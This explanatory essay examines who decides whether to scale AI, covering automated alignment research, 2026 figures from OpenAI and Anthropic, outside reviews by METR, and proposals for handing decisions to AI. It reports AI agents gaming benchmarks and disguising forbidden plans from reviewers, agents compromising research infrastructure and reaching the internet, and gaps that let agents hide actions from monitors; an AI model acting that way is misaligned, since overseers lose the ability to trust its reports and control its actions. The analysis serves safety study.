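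People can step in only if they can recognise a problem. Carlsmith therefore sorts research by how people evaluate it.

Sometimes the people deciding only have to check whether a score goes up. If a developer wants a model to lie less often on a fixed set of questions, for example, anyone can compare its honesty scores before and after training.

Other work resembles normal science. Carlsmith cites the finding that training a model on insecure code can make it notably misaligned. Researchers couldn't use a single score to check whether they had explained this correctly, but a good explanation predicts the results of further experiments. He also puts mathematics in this group, since people are fairly good at agreeing whether a proof is right.

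Conceptual research is work that people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, and in alignment research he includes threat models, overall strategies and safety cases. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on how much insight it took. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because people could test its predictions. Research can also change category over time. In 2018 researchers proposed that two AI systems might debate a question before a human judge. Models were then too weak for much testing, but researchers can now run the debates and count how often the judge reaches the right answer.

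Carlsmith would rely first on empirical work (the first two kinds), because people have a good record of judging it. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over biologists and physicists, since they can read and alter everything inside a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed. He is cautiously optimistic that a great deal of this work would be enough to produce an alignment MVP, without major conceptual advances that no experiment can check. But he concedes that a safety case for the MVP would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many separate findings into one estimate of risk.

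#### Using experiments to make conceptual work checkable

The automated empirical researchers would then work on evaluation itself. Much of this would be scalable oversight, using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Researchers can test these methods on questions that somebody has already answered. Carlsmith suggests, for example, keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then having physicists from other fields try to reproduce them with the model's help. Success would be some evidence that the same method could help people judge other work beyond their expertise.

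Known answers are harder to find in subjects like philosophy, but Carlsmith suggests some tests. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps readers who missed them to notice. They could ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. They could even have AI predict what will happen in a small simulated civilisation, then run the simulation to check.

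People can also evaluate the process that produced the work. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because of its authors' reputations and the reviewers who read it. With AI systems, people can get similar evidence by studying how they behave and what goes on inside them. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train a model on level 1 and check whether it also solves level 2 problems honestly and well. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on level 3.

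This programme could fail in one way if expert work is too far beyond the people judging it, whatever help they get. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if AI systems split up the task and debated the hard points. Human physicists might be just as unable to judge superhuman research. He replies that an MVP only needs to match the best human experts, which makes its work much easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

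Scheming is the more serious difficulty. A scheming model could do the level 2 problems honestly to be trusted with level 3, so the test would reveal little, and people would have to rely on checking the work itself. Carlsmith says that the idea of getting safety research out of schemers "should scare us" and that the first response should be to look for another plan. If a company did it anyway, he would expect more success with empirical than conceptual work, and would want the company to use the results to rule out scheming as soon as possible.

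### What automated researchers have achieved so far

Anthropic has begun with the easiest of the three kinds, where a number goes up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI that people aren't clever enough to supervise directly. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

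share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scored 60%, the student scored 75% after the teacher's lessons, and the student's best possible score was 80%, the share would be 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a total of 800 hours. Each had a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings and a server that returned scores. They recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

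The success only partly carried over to other settings. The best method, which the agents developed on chat tasks, recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The next best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and worsened results on coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a fundamental failure, because it tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, but it thinks such agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

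Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but it ran them to find out. Anthropic's researchers caught these entries and disqualified them. People had also chosen the problem and the measure. They picked this problem because it had a single objective measure, which most alignment problems lack.

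#### Ten alignment failures

In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to reduce in small open models. The problems included deception, flattery and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure instead of doing what the user wants). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Before each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper explaining its method, and it couldn't revise the paper after seeing the result. A monitor checked the code against the paper and the rules. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model.

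Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while the ordinary average would be 53%. The researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

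The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. In the part of the study described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours to train an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

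For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In its summary of the study, Anthropic compares Claude's average of 85% on deception with a human average of 20%, but the best methods were closer, with Claude's only 20% better than the best human proposal.

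The researchers also started 30 new runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents may not need experienced people to suggest methods. But people had already given all 60 runs their most important direction by choosing the failures and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

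AI also did much of the judging. Language models graded some of the benchmarks, and a separate check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of those cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Opus 4.8 ran this check and confirmed each case, so the 2.4% figure depends on how well it can catch copies of itself. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that an agent more determined to cheat might manipulate the tests.

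#### Research without a benchmark

Both studies tested agents only on research where a score could determine success. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. Some alignment failures may have no benchmark for agents to optimize, either because the failures are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so nobody could test hundreds of ideas in 30-minute training runs. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

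To find such failures sooner, they suggest training a model to predict new or rare failures from those seen in earlier models. Anthropic also thinks that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to work, though evaluating the results could then become the main bottleneck. In the running example, A might be excellent at reducing B's known faults, but studies like these would give the company little evidence about whether A could work out which unknown faults to look for.

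### Can AI safely do the evaluating?

All these plans need AI to help with evaluation, since people can't read everything. Critics object that alignment evaluation is the one part of the work that nobody can safely automate. An evaluator must first know what counts as misalignment, such as whether a model that hides a surprise party from a user should fail a test for deception. People can automate the test once they have settled such questions, but they have no independent standard for checking whether an AI has settled them correctly. If people need an aligned AI to judge alignment, they seem to need to solve alignment before they can start.

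Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, makes a related argument that Carlsmith quotes. He and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about alignment for a decade, and the people following the debate couldn't tell who was right, even though Yudkowsky believes both men were honest. He asks how those people would cope with arguments from AI systems that are far more alien and may be lying.

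Carlsmith's best reply to the circularity is that people don't need to solve a field to automate it. For example, they wouldn't need to make much progress in physics to build an AI that could do physics. They can begin with work that experiments can check, use it to find out which evaluation methods give right answers to questions with known answers, and extend those methods step by step. At the start, the AI has to do research as good as the best human experts would do, but it doesn't have to find the final truth about alignment. People can often recognise good work in a field whose main questions remain open, as they do in philosophy.

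Carlsmith is less confident about Yudkowsky's argument. He agrees that persistent disagreement among experts is a reason to worry about human judgement, and that known cases can't prove that a method will work on unknown ones. Experiments also don't remove the need for people to choose a standard. Chen and colleagues could measure deception because people had already decided what would count as deception in each benchmark. Carlsmith's programme can show whether an AI evaluator agrees with such decisions, but it offers much weaker evidence about cases that people haven't decided or would disagree about. His reply therefore works well for testing a model against a standard but less well for choosing the standard. Mistakes in that choice could enter the safety assessment unnoticed.

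### Where these plans draw the line

Of the seven tasks between an experiment and a decision, all these plans have AI run the experiments and do most of the design. They differ more over who chooses research directions. Leike wanted to eventually automate this choice too, from the broad question down to the next piece of code. In Anthropic's studies, people chose the problems and limited the computing power, and the agents could work freely within those limits.

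People and AI share the safety assessment, but AI's part could become very large. Carlsmith counts safety cases and overall strategies as conceptual alignment research, and his MVP does all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at expert level. In the running example, it could write the whole assessment of B and very likely the recommendation too. People would still evaluate both. OpenAI set a public standard for this in 2023, saying that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine-learning and safety community. If it failed to reach very high confidence, it hoped its findings would let the company and the community "plan appropriately", but it did not promise to stop.

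None of these plans gives AI the authority to decide whether to scale or to set the aims behind that decision. This is mostly by default, because they are plans for getting research done and contain no rule about who may start a training run. Carlsmith also thinks that a safe superintelligence will require a deep understanding of how it works, and that by then humans needn't be the ones who have that understanding. If he is right, the fictional developer's leaders could still have the power to refuse to build B when only Model A understood the case for building it.

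## What AI companies reserved for people in 2026

The research plans described so far leave the scaling decision with people mostly by default. Companies that train the most capable models have to settle who decides in practice, because somebody there starts the training runs. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of what their AI systems do and what people still decide. OpenAI also stopped some of its own training, so there are now examples of people using their power to refuse.

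### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI set two targets in October 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, chief executive Sam Altman predicted that by September 2026 the company would have an AI assistant able to do an intern's research work, and that a more capable system would follow by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that OpenAI first presented the 2028 system as a fully autonomous researcher.

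In a June 2026 post, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote more cautiously about the same date. They believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They thought automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people would keep the long-term role of "deciding what is worth doing". The Decoder sees this as a retreat from full autonomy and leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. But the post still listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, so the change may be more about how OpenAI means to use such a system than whether it will build one.

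In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target, a research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person therefore still has to define the task. OpenAI says people also still choose what the research focuses on and which findings to follow up, and make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deployment.

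According to figures OpenAI published with this statement, its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour by mid-August. This measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds to it. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), an article in Fortune, instead describes the figure as more than three days of research output.

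OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge which of the agents' tasks had succeeded. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A one-line correction and an hour of help both count as interventions. The figure measures how often agents needed steering, but not how carefully anyone checked the results.

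To see what work researchers were handing over, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of AI research activities from Epoch AI, a research group. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' text. This is some evidence that people still choose the directions, but a plan is usually much shorter than the code that carries it out. In the running example, Model A's one-sentence suggestion to stop looking for hidden aims would add very little to a word count.

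### Whether Claude picks better next steps than people do

Anthropic similarly distinguishes carrying out research from choosing its goals. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short of them in choosing goals. The company thinks people are better, for now, at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. These judgements belong mostly to tasks 3 and 4 of the seven, choosing research directions and assessing results.

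Anthropic has tried to measure whether this advantage is shrinking. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that moment, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model that could see the rest of the session then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

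Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. The test covered 129 moments, so each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person's choice left room for improvement, and it says the comparison isn't like for like, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. To check whether the judge favoured the models, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the person's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

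Suppose the two results cover every moment in a research session, so that Mythos Preview beats people in 64% of the moments where they went astray and 20% of the rest. It would then win more than half the time overall only if people went astray in more than about 68% of all moments, since 0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 is roughly 0.5. Skilled researchers probably don't go wrong that often.

The judge also had the result of the researcher's step but could only guess at what the model's would have led to. Deciding what to try next with a crashing program is also very different from deciding what a safety team should study for the next three months. Anthropic calls the result an early signal that AI is improving at the judgement calls research depends on, which seems about right.

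If the trend continues, Anthropic thinks the most likely outcome is that AI does much of the development work while people set directions and judge results. It also considers a future in which AI systems build their own successors and people mostly do oversight. It suggests that those systems might find new solutions to alignment, or be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't. Anthropic presents this as a possibility and not a plan, but if AI systems did halt development, they would have made at least one scaling decision.

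### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

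- At AL3, AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

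When AI "leads" work at AL4, a person still supplies the goal and supervises, whereas the leader of a human research team usually has a say in what the team works on. The 26% means that people direct a growing part of the work less closely than before, but not that Claude makes a quarter of the company's decisions.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. This method should work well for coding, which leaves a long written record, but it may miss a conversation in which two executives agree to delay a model. Business Today's *Anthropic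 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI.

Anthropic also published figures on how it oversees its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

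The second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so it must process between 50 and 100 million a week. People therefore see about one transcript in every one to two million this way. This isn't the only human oversight, because staff also see agents' work while directing it. But when the monitors flag something as suspicious, other AI systems largely determine whether a person hears about it.

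The third set of figures shows how Anthropic divides its computing power, which is part of task 3. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. For the AI-driven part of that research, the share was about 12%. The fictional developer, by comparison, starts out giving safety 30%. Anthropic calls its figures conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

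### Where the companies stand on the seven tasks

The table sets out how OpenAI and Anthropic divide the seven tasks, going by what each company has said about itself.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run a specified experiment | Agents do much of this, often with human help on longer tasks | Claude does this as well as skilled people or better |
| 2. Design experiments | People judge which ideas to pursue, and agents take on well-defined tasks | People and Claude share this; in one safety study, Claude designed every experiment |
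| 3. Choose research directions and divide compute | People set the priorities | People choose the problems, and Claude can suggest next steps |
| 4. Turn results into a safety assessment | People judge the results; AI's part is not stated | Staff make the assessment, and Claude supplies some of the measurements |
| 5. Recommend whether to scale | Not stated | Not stated |
| 6. Decide whether to scale | People | People |
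| 7. Set the aims and values | People decide what is worth doing | People supply the goals |

The gap at task 5 matters because leaders who always followed a model's advice on scaling would have handed over the decision in practice. Neither OpenAI's September account nor *When AI builds itself* states whether AI systems give such advice, or how often leaders reject proposals from the systems or the research teams.

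The phrase "people decide" also doesn't specify which people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out how each company handles dangerous capabilities. In their 2025 versions, all three left the decision to people inside the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the chief executive, or someone he designated, made the final decision, which the board could reverse. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Google DeepMind required an internal governance body to approve the safety case before the company released a model that had reached one of its danger thresholds.

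The companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily. According to Kahn, Pachocki argued in an essay published alongside OpenAI's September figures that the frameworks should become mandatory and that outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies should enforce them.

### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI stopped or restricted training three times between July and September 2026. The first time was after it discovered, on 20 July, that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It also linked the agents to an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down the service its training relied on and later restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for deployment. Other work resumed under stronger controls or stayed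 on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

The second case came closer to a decision based on a safety assessment. On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a level defined in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then restricted Astra to more secure research environments before testing was complete.

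OpenAI reported that in the following week, the computing power it allocated to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2% within the training work it analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, because researchers had found other uses for the chips. Something similar could happen in the running example if the leaders refused to train Model B but gave no instructions about the computing power they had set aside for it. Other teams could use that computing power for different capability research, and the refusal would give safety work less time to catch up than the leaders expected.

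The third stop came in September, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI made repairs. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out harder routes.

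AI systems therefore did part of the research into whether it was safe to restart, and OpenAI made the decision. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI disclosed three weeks later, on 23 October, that training had resumed. The day before, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

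These cases are good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up training time for safety, but weaker evidence about what happens when only Model A understands the case for building Model B. In July and September, something had visibly gone wrong, so people could see a reason to stop without following a long argument about a model's hidden aims. In August, OpenAI had evidence about a specific, dangerous skill. OpenAI's September account also attributes the decisions to the company as a whole, so we can't tell from it who made them or whether anyone objected.

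Future warnings may be harder to see. Companies often look for bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki warned that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning or complete some complex tasks without writing any. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Kahn sees a tension between this and Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, which is the need to build defences, including against dangerous AI.

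Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that everyone could verify. A company can pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this accomplishes much less because it mostly changes who is in front. The fictional developer's leaders face the same problem of lead time, and would find it easier to refuse Model B if their rival had agreed to refuse as well.

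### What outsiders have been able to check

In May 2026, METR published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the tests meant to measure its autonomy. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" couldn't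 establish that the risk was very low.

Five people at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, but one of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but warned that following up only with those who gave worrying answers could bias the result. METR accepted the low estimate largely because of its own tests, and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

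METR also questioned the assumption that risk stays low until AI automates research completely. It thinks that if AI does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyses the results, progress could accelerate massively even while people set the overall direction. That could bring the dangers that Anthropic's report was meant to rule out. Both companies expect a similar division of work in the near future. Having people set research directions may be valuable for other reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will have time to make good decisions.

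The second review, METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*, was less reassuring. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR, an outside group with access to private evidence, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether a company has crossed its own threshold can affect what it has to do next.

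Readers can't easily judge the disagreement for themselves. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* by METR (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

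METR has had to negotiate what it may publish. For the May review, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, though it neither used the veto nor redacted anything. METR said then that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Confidentiality may prevent the people best placed to criticise a company's decision from showing their evidence.

Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index. They could tell the public that the company was about to make a mistake, but none of their duties includes the power to stop a training run. Other technology executives disagree about how much outsiders should do. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic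 says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

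## Plans in which AI also decides whether to scale

People still made the scaling decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but two safety researchers have described how a developer might eventually hand them to AI. Josh Clymer wrote in February 2025 about how to "pass the buck" to AI safely, and a year later Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out what full deference to AI would require. Both were writing about future models, and both would have the developer test a model thoroughly before letting it make these decisions.

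### What AI would take over

Clymer says his goal as a safety researcher is to put himself out of a job. By his definition, a developer has "passed the buck" once AI agents do most of its software research and development and human oversight has little effect on safety. A company could reach that point even if people still formally approved every deployment. Clymer thinks people should concentrate on making weaker models trustworthy, since these are easier to evaluate, and leave the rest of the work to those models. He doesn't think people need to work out how to align a superintelligence before handing over the work.

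He describes three strategies, which he compares to the options of a chief executive who needs somebody to run an important project.

1. One handover. The executive hires an experienced manager to run everything. The developer gives Model A the whole remaining task of creating a safe superintelligence, so A makes every scaling decision along the way.
2. Repeated handover. The executive hires a recruiter, who finds either a manager or a better recruiter. A only has to produce a Model B that is fit to take over, and B does the same for Model C. A decides when B is ready, and B decides when C is.
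3. An AI adviser. The executive asks a credible friend whether the friend would be right for the job. The developer asks A whether it should trust A with either of the tasks above, and A may run experiments before answering. The leaders can reject the advice, but if they follow it, they may have made their last scaling decision.

Full deference is closest to the repeated handover. The AI systems would build their successors, decide strategy and manage risks from outside the project. Greenblatt's examples of these risks include a rival's AI becoming misaligned, attacks by hostile states or terrorists, and AI degrading public information so badly that people can't find out what is true. In the running example, A would design and train B, monitor the rival and choose the training date.

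Deference is full when the company trusts AI with everything and could no longer stop it if it turned out to be seeking power. Trust and loss of control can both vary by degree, so deference can be partial. Suppose A is excellent at research but has poor strategic judgement. People could rely on A's alignment work while still deciding when to train B and C, and let a later model take over strategy once it was good enough. Greenblatt expects such mixtures to matter well before full deference, but he sees them as a stage on the way to it. Once AI systems can reliably improve their successors, he would move to full deference because human thinking could quickly become too slow to compete.

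He imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of AI copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, if the leaders took two weeks to review a proposal, A would wait for nearly two years of its own working time.

The AI systems may also end up choosing when to advance capabilities, because the right moment depends on how much safety work remains, how close the rival is and what other dangers are developing, all of which may change within days. Greenblatt thinks total risk might sometimes be lower if the AI systems built a successor whose alignment they couldn't be confident in, for instance because they urgently needed its abilities to slow down a more dangerous project. Somebody would have to compare the uncertain risks from the successor and the rival, and the leaders might not be able to learn enough about either in time.

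### Safer than the people it replaces

Clymer asks whether giving a task to AI is safer than continuing under human oversight, rather than how safe the handover would be in absolute terms. Human oversight has its own risks, since people may leak secrets, tamper with training data, collude with misaligned agents or make mistakes. To simplify the comparison, he imagines an organisation in which an AI replaces each person and nothing else changes.

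He thinks passing the buck improves safety if the AI meets two conditions:

- It is more capable than the people it replaces in every respect that matters for the task, including foreseeing the effects of its actions and considering where it might be wrong.
- It is more trustworthy than those people. It must be about as safe as it appears in tests and remain at least as safe as they would be until the task is finished.

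Clymer expects capability to be fairly easy to test, with methods like those used in hiring. Experts can question A at length, and staff can see how well it does in their daily work. A new model has no career history, but the developer could leave AI research from 2024 and 2025 out of the training data and see whether A rediscovers the results faster than people did. Such tests are expensive, so a company could probably run only a few.

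Trustworthiness is harder to show. The most direct argument is that A isn't faking its good behaviour and has behaved well on similar tasks. If the work then gets harder in small steps, A's agents can test themselves and correct small faults before they grow. But if the agents are all copies, one persuasive bad idea could spread to all of them. Clymer therefore requires that different agents go wrong in different circumstances, so that some can catch the others' mistakes.

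Clymer also offers arguments for cases where the developer is less sure of A's alignment. The agents could monitor one another so that several would have to misbehave at almost the same time to escape notice. He compares this to a dictatorship, such as Nicolae Ceaușescu's in Romania, in which almost everyone hates the ruler but can't coordinate a revolt. The developer might also reward agents for reporting one another, though this works only if they have different goals and believe they will receive the reward. Clymer considers automatic monitoring brittle and would use it mainly as a second layer of protection.

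#### What the comparison leaves out

Suppose the developer estimates a 30% chance of catastrophe if people oversee the work on B and a 25% chance if A does. The handover passes Clymer's test, but the leaders might find both figures unacceptable and prefer not to build B. Clymer acknowledges that he isn't measuring absolute risk or doing a full cost-benefit analysis. His test can help a company decide who should oversee a project that is going ahead, but it doesn't settle whether the project should go ahead, which is the scaling decision in the running example.

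Greenblatt would hand over to AI once his best guess was that deferring was better than the alternatives available at the time, such as pressing on without full deference or spending longer on preparation. He warns that handing over at that point might be extremely risky if time was running out. With too little time left, he thinks it could even make sense to defer to models that were probably scheming. So if a company following his advice handed over, that would be weak evidence that its AI was safe.

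A commenter on Clymer's proposal questioned whether good behaviour in one job predicts good decisions in another. A kind, well-behaved musician might ruin the economy if put in charge of it, even if his kindness was sincere. Clymer replied that developers would have to establish the AI's skill separately. He also thought the agents wouldn't need to reason about new moral problems when the stakes were high, because people would train them to follow instructions. The commenter pointed out that an agent can follow instructions and still make decisions.

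The commenter seems right about the scaling decision. If the leaders tell A to build B when it is safe enough but don't tell it what "safe enough" means, A has to decide. Tests of A's research ability won't show whether it would decide as the leaders would.

### Can an AI vouch for itself?

The adviser strategy looks circular, because A's answer is useful only if A is trustworthy, which is what the developer wants to find out. Suppose the leaders think there is a 20% chance that A is scheming. A schemer always recommends itself, while an honest A does so only 60% of the time, because it often finds that it isn't ready. If A says yes, the probability that it is scheming rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 29%, so the leaders should trust it less. They would learn much more if A said no, since in this example only an honest model does that.

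Clymer proposes that people check how the adviser reached its conclusion. The adviser, which in Clymer's example is a different system from A, would do its research before the handover, while people still supervised it and could limit what it did. It might do the equivalent of several years of human work and then conclude that the developer should trust A, or that further research was unlikely to change its assessment.

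The developer then needs the adviser's argument that A is fit to take over, and a second argument, made by people, that the adviser behaved like a well-meaning human expert throughout. If it did, its conclusion is about as good as the one the developer's own researchers would have reached with several more years. People would support the second argument partly by sampling the records of the adviser's work.

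This breaks the circle if the checks work, because the developer no longer has to trust A's claims. But the checks are probably better at finding false results than at noticing that results are missing. Clymer acknowledges that an agent could sabotage research by omission, for instance by avoiding a promising approach that people would have pursued, and that the developer doesn't know everything the adviser ought to consider. Ideally, he would combine the adviser with another strategy and have people understand what the handed-over task involves.

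Yudkowsky raised his doubts about human judges with Clymer too, giving the example of a charitable foundation with mistaken views about when advanced AI will arrive. If the foundation trains a model on its own judgements of which essays are good, it has no obvious way to get one that identifies those views as groundless.

Clymer replied by proposing a chain of small steps. The developer would first build a model that faithfully imitates a top researcher working for three months. Copies of that model would then build and check one that imitates six months of work, and so on until a model could do the equivalent of decades of work. He thinks each step would be small enough that a large change in behaviour would probably mean the new model had been faking.

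Another commenter asked what the developer should do if it caught a model faking, since training the model against the warning signs might only make it better at hiding. Clymer agreed that this was the main problem for people to solve and thought they could make progress on it through experiments. His answer to the circularity therefore relies on people recognising a scheming model at the first step, before they have any trustworthy AI to help them.

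### Why the first model should be only just capable enough

Greenblatt prefers to defer to relatively weak models, which should be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, partly to simplify that first step. He would aim for models no cleverer than top human experts. Such models could already do a great deal because they would be fast and numerous.

A weaker model also gives people more time to work with it while they can still control it. Training a model beyond that point is risky even if the developer has a good test for scheming, because the developer might irrationally deploy a model that fails the test. A weaker model would also do less damage if somebody stole it or used it to seize power, though Greenblatt thinks these dangers would be serious by then anyway.

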